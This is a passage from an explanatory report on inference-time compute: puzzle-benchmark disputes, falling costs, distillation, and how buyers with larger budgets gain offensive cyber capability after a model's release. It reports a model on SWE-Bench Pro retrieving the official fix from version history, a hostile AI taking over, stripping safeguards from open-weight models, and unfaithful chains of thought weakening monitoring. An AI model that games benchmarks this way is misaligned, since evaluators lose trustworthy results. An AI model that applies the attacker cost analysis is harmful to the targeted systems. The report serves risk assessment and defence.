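| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost 0% |

Most of the models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, which was too few to list a solution for 13 disks. Another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the test marked the models as wrong. Lawsen also asked several models to write a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

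Shojaee and colleagues at Apple removed the impossible river puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. But the models had started to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the token limit, as Lawsen conceded. Lawsen thought the models were choosing to cut long answers short, and some outputs included statements to that effect. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40 of 255, so the models were making mistakes rather than abbreviating their answers. Giving the models the correct procedure didn't help either. Writing a well-known program is also weaker evidence of ability than carrying it out, since the models had probably seen the program in training.

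Lawsen was therefore right about the largest puzzles, but these models did fail on smaller ones, as the Apple team said. Those failures were weaker evidence of a fundamental barrier because, as the table shows, a small constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse when each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier on 12 disks than on 10.

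Later systems went far beyond these sizes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. It gave each move to a separate model call and took votes on the answer. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that voting on single moves was not enough for Checker Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. A few positions were so hard that the model usually gave the same wrong move, so more votes didn't help. When the model also planned eight moves ahead and the system combined overlapping plans, GPT-5.2 at low effort solved puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves, in 80% of runs.

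Both systems relied on software to divide up the work, and Pushkin and Abbé supplied the solution strategy. Results for models working alone are mixed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeeded at block-stacking puzzles, and that their reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan instead of shrinking. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, and still found that performance dropped sharply beyond a certain size. The size at which models fail has changed, but a model that has to write out every step can still fail if the puzzle is long enough.

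A test that is too easy can also hide the value of extra compute. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got the same scores at all five effort levels on two software tasks because it had already earned every available point at the default setting. Its remaining failures were the same at every level and came from two faults in the verifier.

Benchmarks can also make extra inference compute look more useful than it is. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, some projects' version history contained the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at its highest tested setting, while its success rate rose from 61% to 77%. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59% at both settings. The sample had only 44 tasks, but the extra compute seems to have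 helped mainly by leading the model to the existing fix.

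## What inference costs, and how distillation lowers it

### The price of being first

The first model to reach a new score often does so at a price few customers would pay. OpenAI's o3 did this on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles in December 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, from ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 budget and 87.5% with far more compute. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, notes that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, and that the expensive one used about 172 times as much compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 5 percentage points.

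At that ratio, the expensive setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize later raised its estimate to perhaps $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. Customers could not buy this result, because OpenAI later released a different version of o3, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains.

About a year and a half later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached the same score for less than a dollar. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results on the original puzzles and on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor:

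| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | No result | No result |

An untrained person would charge $3. The expensive o3 run cost at least a thousand times that amount, while Opus 4.8 at low effort costs less than a quarter of the human price. Returns still diminish within a single model. Going from high to max effort more than doubles the cost and raises the score by half a point.

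By then, the expensive frontier benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, on which Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% for about $10,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September 2026 results of a much better model, tested with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold carried forward only the notes the model chose to write, while OpenAI's also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and compacted long contexts.

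| Effort | Standard scaffold | OpenAI's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

With both scaffolds, the highest effort setting was also the cheapest, probably because a model that works out the rules early needs fewer turns, and it rereads its context on every turn. More thinking per turn can therefore lower the total cost. The scaffold mattered as much as the effort setting. On games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, OpenAI's used 49% fewer tokens. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five of its Astra metrics after launch, so small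 differences in the table deserve little weight.

Better models drove most of the progress on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* shows the best score rising from 7.8% on 9 July 2026 to 30.2% on 24 July and 99.95% on 2 September. Astra's best run cost less than twice as much as Opus 4.8's earlier run.

### Longer tasks, or a higher price for the same work

METR's time horizons leave out what a run costs. If costs rise faster than the horizon, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, looked for this by calculating an hourly cost:

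hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon / length of that horizon

The hourly cost is based on the time a skilled person would need, so an agent that spends $20 on a task that would take that person two hours costs $10 an hour, however fast it works. Ord read the costs from a METR chart of time horizon against spending. Each agent's horizon at first grows faster than its spending, then more slowly, and finally levels off. The sweet spot is the point on the curve with the lowest hourly cost. The saturation point comes later, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

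At the task lengths where they are most cost-effective, agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more on tasks near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much ($240 instead of $10). A 90-minute task cost $525 with o3, compared with $180 for a person, and o3 would fail half of such tasks.

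Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that inference spending was driving part of METR's trend, and that practical use would fall further behind it. But the chart covered only a few models, and METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of o1, so these estimates may have been several times too high.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, objects that a rising bill can have two very different causes. An agent may be doing a larger job, which would also cost more if a person did it. Or it may be spending more relative to the human wage for the same job. Greenblatt reserves the term inference scaling for the increase in relative cost. Here is a made-up example, with a person who costs $120 an hour:

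| | Length of task | Cost of the agent | Cost of a person | Agent's cost relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $6 | $120 | 5% |
| New model | 10 hours | $60 | $1,200 | 5% |
| Old model with a larger budget | 2 hours | $120 | $240 | 50% |

The new model costs ten times as much per task but does ten times as much work. Another improvement of this kind could take it to 100-hour tasks at the same 5% of what a person would charge. Giving the old model a larger budget costs 20 times as much for twice the work. If that pattern continued, a four-hour task would cost $2,400, five times a person's price. Only the new model's kind of progress can continue for long before the agent becomes uneconomic.

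Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this sustainable kind, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The essay's charts use invented data, so they help explain the question but aren't evidence for an answer.

In an exchange below the essay, Ord replied that successive models' cost curves often cross, so a new model isn't always cheaper at every task length. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves come from cutting runs off early, so an agent that submits its answer only at the end appears to fail at a small budget, even if it could have finished sooner when told to. Ord accepted the point. Because of the cut-off, the chart also shows a spending limit high enough for the most expensive tasks. The agent spends less than that on most other tasks, so Ord's hourly costs are probably too high.

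AISI's token counts partly support each side. In the cheapest successful runs, tokens rose no faster than human working time, so the relative cost would not rise with task length. But AISI's rough token figures for typical tasks rise much faster than working time.

For long programming tasks with good tests, inference can cost very little compared with human labor. An engineer paid $120 an hour for a 40-hour week would cost between $9,600 and $81,600 for the 2 to 17 weeks that the gotree job might take. Claude Opus 4.7's run cost $251, which is between 0.3% and 2.6% as much. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly says that, on tasks that are easy and cheap to check, AI systems can often do work that would take the best experts months, using large amounts of inference compute that still cost much less than the experts would.

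### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

A company can't spread inference costs over more users, but Epoch AI doubts that the burden will last. It roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for about the same score. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months, equivalent to about 5 in a year.

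Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, reached the same range with more data. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the token price at the time. They then estimated how that cost changed at a fixed score. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on science questions and competition mathematics. The estimate for software tasks was similar but much less certain.

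Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and part from competition between sellers. To isolate technical progress, the team looked only at open-weight models and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Any company can host these models, which leaves little room for high margins. The remaining improvement was about threefold per year. It includes smaller models that match older large ones and software that generates each token with less computation. Models can also learn to reason more briefly, as Epoch AI says Claude did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

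Ruiloba Portilla found a much faster decline, with costs falling by a median factor of 73 a year. The analysis used the Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks that the company Artificial Analysis runs on AI models. For each of several score thresholds, Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cost of the cheapest model that had reached it so far and fitted a line to the logarithm of that cost. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra on the index at about $4 per task.

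The choice of rate makes a large practical difference. Suppose a new capability first costs $50,000 per task, and a person would do the same task for $3,000:

| Annual fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until the AI costs $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $10,000 | $2,000 | 21 months |
| 10 times | $5,000 | $500 | 15 months |
| 73 times | $685 | $9 | 8 months |

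One common explanation for such gaps is that some estimates track the price per token but ignore how many tokens a model uses. Because reasoning models use so many, a fall in the token price can overstate the saving. This explains why Gundlach and colleagues found slower declines than some earlier work, including an Epoch AI estimate of a median 50-fold decline per year, but it can't explain Ruiloba Portilla's figure, which also counts the tokens used.

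The starting point probably matters more. Each of Ruiloba Portilla's lines begins with the first model to pass a threshold, which may be very expensive. At one threshold that model was o1, and the cost fell so steeply afterwards that including this threshold raised the average annual fall, weighted by statistical precision, from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Short periods exaggerate the effect, because a tenfold fall in three months becomes 10,000-fold when annualized.

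The ARC-AGI figures have the same problem. The price of a score around 88% fell roughly 300-fold a year between o3's $3,000 run and Opus 4.8. If the comparison starts from o3's $17 setting instead, the price fell only about ninefold a year, although Opus 4.8 also scored higher than o3 did at that setting.

Prices also fall at different rates for different levels of ability. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. New capabilities seem to get cheaper fastest soon after they appear, when developers have had little time to make them efficient. A fall of 5 to 10 times a year is the better-supported estimate for a typical established capability, though a faster fall is plausible for one that a laboratory has just reached by brute force.

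Over the same period, however, the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. On GPQA Diamond, holding that cost fixed roughly halves the measured rate of progress. Buyers who always want the best model therefore pay more each year, although they could get the same capability for much less by waiting a year.

### Turning inference into training

Distillation is one of the ways in which costs fall. A developer pays for a lot of inference once, then trains a model on the results so that later users need less of it. Take the model with 100 billion parameters from the earlier examples, and suppose it usually needs many attempts to solve a hard problem:

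1. The developer collects 100,000 problems with checkable answers. The model makes 100 attempts at each, with 10,000 tokens per attempt. This takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, about 1.7% of what pretraining took.
2. A program checks the answers and keeps one correct solution for each problem that has any. Suppose there are 60,000.
3. The developer trains a model to predict the kept solutions token by token, just as in pretraining. This adds only 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
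4. Users run the trained model once instead of making 100 attempts.

If one attempt by the new model is as good as 100 by the old one, each question saves 99 attempts, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The savings match the compute used for distillation after about 103,000 questions, which a service with a billion questions a day receives in nine seconds. That assumption is optimistic. If one new attempt is worth only ten old ones, it takes about 1.1 million questions, which is still a small number for a popular product.

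The new model can be the old one with further training, or a smaller one that uses less compute per token. The developer can train it on the old model's full solutions, which teaches it to reason in the same way, or only on the final answers, which pushes it to leave out the steps.

### AlphaGo Zero and repeated distillation

After one round, the developer can give the improved model more inference compute and distil its results again. Forethought traces this idea to AlphaGo Zero, the program with which DeepMind mastered the board game Go in 2017. Its neural network looked at a position and estimated which moves a skilled player would make and who would win. Training repeated these steps:

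1. A tree search called the network thousands of times to look ahead before each move. This is the amplification step, because the network plays much better with the search than without it.
2. The program played 25,000 games against itself in this way.
3. Further training made the network's first impression of each position closer to the search's choice of move and to the actual winner. This is the distillation step.
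4. The search started again with the better network, and so became stronger too.

After 36 hours, the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network could no longer get better at predicting the search.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
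| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | Low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The network had reached the level of a human professional without looking ahead. Distillation had turned much of the inference compute used in training into an ability that took almost no compute to use. But search still added 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the same network with search. Even in a game with perfect rules and clear winners, inference compute during play was still valuable after distillation.

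Paul Christiano proposed a similar loop for AI safety in 2017, now called iterated distillation and amplification. Applied to language models, it would start with a model such as GPT-4o and amplify it with long reasoning or many calls. The next model would learn to give the resulting answers without the hidden steps. Forethought thinks this could greatly speed up progress but doesn't know whether it would work, because the loop might soon stop improving the model or need a much larger network each time.

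DeepSeek used a simpler, single-round process to train Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. These models learned to write out their reasoning as R1 does, so any saving in compute comes from their size, not from shorter answers. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token. The smallest of these models has 1.5 billion and needs about a twenty-fifth of R1's compute per token, while the largest has 70 billion and needs almost twice as much as R1. Yue and colleagues' tests showed that such training can pass on abilities as well as reduce the compute needed to use them.

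Labs can also use inference to make training data for the next base model, by generating many proofs or programs, checking them and adding the best to the pretraining data. Forethought mentions suggestions that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to help train o3. RLVR also consists largely of inference.

The developer does all this before release. A model that is cheap to use may get its ability from a huge amount of earlier inference, which users can't see in its price or the length of its answers. Forethought warns that a company could greatly improve its best model this way without outsiders knowing.

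Public data offer only indirect signs of such a loop. Ruiloba Portilla found that models are shrinking relative to the size that the Chinchilla rule recommends for their training compute, by about half every 15 months. Smaller models make it cheaper both to generate training data and to serve customers, so the trend doesn't show which purpose developers had in mind.

### Limits of distillation

A developer can keep only solutions that the model finds at least occasionally and that can be checked. Any wrong solutions that the verifier accepts go into the training data. In the earlier example with a 10% success rate and a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers, nearly a third of the kept solutions would be wrong. AlphaGo Zero avoided this because the rules of Go determine the winner. For essays, Forethought suggests several rounds of editing followed by an assessment of originality and errors,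 but a model that learns from such assessments will also learn the assessor's blind spots.

Distillation can remove repetition and false starts from a chain of thought, but a long serial problem, such as tracking a ball under shuffled cups, still needs its intermediate steps.

Laber and colleagues' addition tests on DeepSeek's distilled models showed that small models have limits. Epoch AI considers heavily distilled models more brittle in general and says they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in prices may not carry over to ordinary work. It also expects strong general agents to need some minimum size. One possible reason, from work by Huang and colleagues that Ruiloba Portilla cites, is that below a critical size, common tasks take up a model's limited capacity, so it can't learn the rare and complex ones even with unlimited data.

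## Who can buy dangerous capability after release

Before releasing a model, a developer may test how far it can get with a cyberattack or a weapons problem on a fixed budget. If results keep improving as spending per task rises, that test measures only what the model can do at that budget. A user who later pays for more tokens can get further with the same model than its developer did, so how dangerous the model is depends partly on how much the user spends.

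Evaluators often report the score at which a model's curve flattens, but METR (2026) points out that this score isn't well defined if the curve never flattens. An alternative is to report the least spending that reaches a target score. For a dangerous ability, that price determines who can afford it. McFadyen and colleagues likewise argue that evaluators need to test both large and small budgets to learn what well-resourced and poorer actors could achieve. Tillman expects testing for dangerous capabilities to become much harder as models learn to use more compute per task than they used in training.

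This matters only where performance still rises with more inference compute at budgets people can afford. Performance on HealthBench does not keep rising at those budgets. The best evidence of continued gains comes from cybersecurity.

### The March 2026 cyber study

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports experiments that the institute ran with Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI systems. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private tasks, which require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a test system. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

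Newer models again gained more from larger token budgets than older ones did, and benefited from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates on AISI's tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget.

These runs were cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and none reached $60. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones, though it approached $100 for a few. Evaluators spend much more in total because they have to run many tasks several times each, which a user with one target doesn't need to do.

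The study covers only cyber tasks, its samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely, and it can't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Its token budgets were probably also too small to show peak performance, since some models were still improving at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, the simulated network attack.

### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure called expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, then

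expected cost per success = c / p

Irregular gives results for a leading model on two challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Network intrusion | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

At a success rate of 1.7% per run, one success on the cryptography challenge costs an average of $224, which many people could afford. That amount pays for 59 runs, which have a 64% chance of producing at least one success, so an attacker may need to spend more. A 90% chance takes 135 runs and costs $514.

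The price of a successful run alone understates the cost of achieving a success. On the network challenge, successful runs cost only $7.15 on average because the model stops when it succeeds, while failed runs continue to the limit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The full search took 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000, and it also produced several dozen other findings.

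The cost per success also depends on the token budget for each run. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult challenges, the cost falls and then rises as this budget grows. Very short runs hardly ever succeed, while very long ones often continue after a fatal mistake. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run uses its full budget, a success takes an average of 40 million tokens with short runs and 167 million with long ones. An attacker who can retry freely would choose short runs, except on tasks that only a long run can solve.

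Even when every run fails, the total spent gives a rough lower bound on the cost per success. If n independent runs all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a success costs at least about a third of the total spent. If a model fails a task after $10,000 of attempts, a success therefore probably costs more than $3,300, but if the attempts stopped after $2, a success might cost less than a dollar.

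### What three budgets buy

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hard tasks when the user spends $100 on each, and each tenfold increase in spending raises its success rate by a fixed number of percentage points. In the last column of this table, the user instead divides the whole budget among many separate targets, at Irregular's $965 per success.

| Buyer | Budget | Success on one task, at 5 points per tenfold increase | Success on one task, at 15 points per tenfold increase | Expected successes across many targets |
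|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $100 | 20% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Criminal group | $100,000 | 35% | 65% | 104 |
| State | $10 million | 45% | 95% | About 10,400 |

With the shallow slope, a state that outspends an individual by a factor of 100,000 scores only 25 percentage points higher. With the steep slope, it can solve almost every task in the set. If the model reaches its ceiling on a task at $100, spending more does not improve its performance on that task. Returns are logarithmic only for a single task, but the number of successful attacks on separate targets rises in proportion to spending, as long as there are enough similar targets.

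Published estimates differ on how much a larger token budget lengthens a model's time horizon. In AISI's tests, 20 times as many tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study in which five times as many tokens lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A tenfold budget therefore multiplies the horizon by about 4.5 on AISI's figures and 5.7 on Lyptus's. Extended over the 100,000-fold gap between the individual and the state, these rates would give the state a horizon about 1,800 times as long on AISI's figures and about 6,200 times as long on Lyptus's.

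Neither number is a sensible forecast. AISI's horizon estimates stop at 50 million tokens, or around $10 per run, and its longest runs, at 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The criminal group and the state have budgets far larger than any that these tests covered for a single task.

A state may also care less about the price. Irregular notes that when a skilled group attacks one specific target, a failed attempt can alert the defenders or close the way in. The group then needs a high chance of success within a few attempts, so a low cost per success doesn't help much. Such groups already employ human experts, so AI may make the biggest difference to people without them.

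In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested how much offensive cyber capability an individual can buy. In an earlier study by RAND, their research institute, people almost never solved the harder security challenges, even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. The team then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no knowledge of cybersecurity. Because the cost was so low, the improvement more likely came from better models and tools than from larger budgets. The challenges had no active defenders, though, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on well-run systems.

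Falling prices also reduce the advantage of a large budget. If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, then in about three to four years $100 will buy what $100,000 buys now. Until then, the slope determines how much the richer buyer gains.

### Why expensive inference could limit the harm

If pretraining stalls and new capabilities come mainly from using more inference compute on each task, a developer could run fewer copies of a new model (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many.

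The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace if they relied heavily on inference compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord imagines getting the equivalent of two GPT generations from inference alone, which would make each use about 10,000 times as expensive. A system that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour. Researchers could study it and governments could see it demonstrated before it was cheap enough to change the economy. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a hostile AI might not find enough compute in the world to run the copies it needed to take over.

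Ord applies the same reasoning to open-weight models and to stolen weights. If training accounts for 99% of the compute behind a model's work, anyone who gets the weights for free avoids nearly all of the cost, but if it accounts for only 1%, they still have to pay nearly all of it. Ord calls this "bring your own compute". *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* similarly argues that a terrorist group with a stolen model would struggle to pay for much output. But it adds that a smaller model that relies on long reasoning is easier to steal because its file is smaller.

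The argument is weaker now than when Ord made it. OpenAI's 2026 loss figures show base models improving quickly again, and distillation can move the benefit of earlier inference into the weights. Both make the weights more useful to whoever obtains them. Falling prices also weaken the argument. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, inference that costs $10,000 an hour will cost $100 an hour in two to three years. Ord expects prices to stop falling at some point, but nobody knows at what level.

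### Few expensive runs or many cheap ones

Ord makes an exception for people who want high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information needed for chemical or biological weapons. They don't need to run a model at scale, and inference scaling increases the number of models that could reach the level they need. How much protection expensive inference provides therefore depends on the harm:

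| Harm | What it requires | Protection from expensive inference |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining specialist knowledge for a weapon | A few good answers, at almost any price | Weak |
| Breaking into one well-defended system | A few attempts with a high chance of success | Weak against a state, stronger against an individual |
| Attacking many poorly defended systems | Many attempts, each cheaper than its expected gain | Strong until prices fall |
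| Running a huge number of AI workers or hostile copies | Continuous inference on a very large scale | Strongest |

When an attacker targets many systems, profit depends directly on the price of inference. Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in simulation on 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, and the simulated thefts were worth $3,694. GPT-5's run cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per flaw.

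The profit would have been $218, so a 10% increase in the cost of inference would have turned it into a loss. If inference had cost a fifth as much, the profit would have been about $3,000. By contrast, a group that wants one piece of weapons information has no revenue to compare with its costs. If it can recognise a correct answer, it can keep paying until it succeeds or runs out of money.

A single success can also do lasting harm. An attacker who steals a database still has the data even if the next thousand attempts fail. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to risk when attackers can retry at little cost.

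### Open weights and hosted models

A developer that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then remove the safeguards and run private, unmonitored copies. If a better scaffold later makes the model more dangerous, the developer can't recall it.

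In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models. Supplying the compute is therefore a small obstacle to a single attack.

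More tokens did not close the capability gap. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish its weights, performed well below the newest frontier models. This gap gives defenders some time to prepare.

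With hosted models, the provider can refuse to help however much the user offers to pay. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave models 39 offensive security challenges three times each, with at most $2.10 for each attempt except where a lower cap applied. The models below all had the $2.10 cap:

| Model | Refusals in 117 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% |
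| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 0 | 86.4% |

The scores for Fable 5 and Sol reflect their safeguards rather than their ability. Refusals by the strongest models did little to stop people getting such help, since an older model, a smaller one and an open-weight one solved most of the challenges. A provider can also restrict access. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure.

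A long run gives the provider more to inspect, including the user's payments and thousands of commands. An outside regulator who sees only a company's total compute would learn much less. Ord points out that even a millionfold increase in inference for a single use can be small next to the compute used to train the model. He thinks requiring cloud companies to identify their customers might still help.

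*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that this route to capability is easier to oversee than larger pretraining runs, because more of the model's thinking appears as text that people and monitoring software can read. The main weakness is that a chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer. An attacker running a private copy of an open-weight model can also avoid this kind of oversight, because no one else can read the text.

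### What defenders gain

Defenders can buy inference too, but it doesn't help equally with all their work. Kassianik and colleagues compared the offensive challenges with 31 questions that a model answers by investigating past attacks in a company's security logs. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, raising the spending limit on the offensive challenges from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased its success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%, or about 25 points per tenfold increase in the limit. On the investigations, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, or about 3 points per tenfold increase.

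Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% on the investigations at the lower limit and made 603 tool calls, compared with 4,450 for DeepSeek. Choosing the right searches mattered more than making many, so a better model helped more than a larger budget. The exact scores are less reliable, because the logs and questions had been public for years and some models could answer many of the questions without tools.

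Extra spending is more useful when defenders search their own software for flaws. Suppose each run costs $20 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw. An attacker who spends $2,000 on 100 runs has a 9.5% chance of finding it. If the software's owner first spends $20,000 on 1,000 runs and fixes whatever they find, the flaw has a 37% chance of remaining, which cuts the attacker's chance to 3.5%. The owner pays for the search once, and everyone who installs the update benefits.

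Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run for this reason. They compare AI with fuzzers, which look for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzers became a standard defensive tool despite early worries that they would help attackers. The team also warns that attackers could have the advantage during the transition, which is why Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview first.

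After a model finds a software flaw, people still have to confirm it, write a fix and get users to install it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model had found thousands of serious potential flaws, but developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them.

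## Compute thresholds and safety tests when capability depends on spending

Governments can't test every AI model for dangerous abilities, so several laws use a training-compute threshold to decide which models need closer scrutiny. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), training compute is a practical measure because it combines a model's size and its amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission considers it an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present. A developer can also calculate 6ND before training starts, but can't test capabilities until the model exists. Ord adds that a high threshold lets regulators concentrate on a handful of systems and leave most others alone.

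Compute that users buy after release doesn't count towards these thresholds, so a model's status under them is the same whether its users spend ten cents or $10,000 on a task.

### What counts as training compute

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its provider must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it can amend the threshold. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

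The Commission's guidelines set out what a provider should include:

| Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
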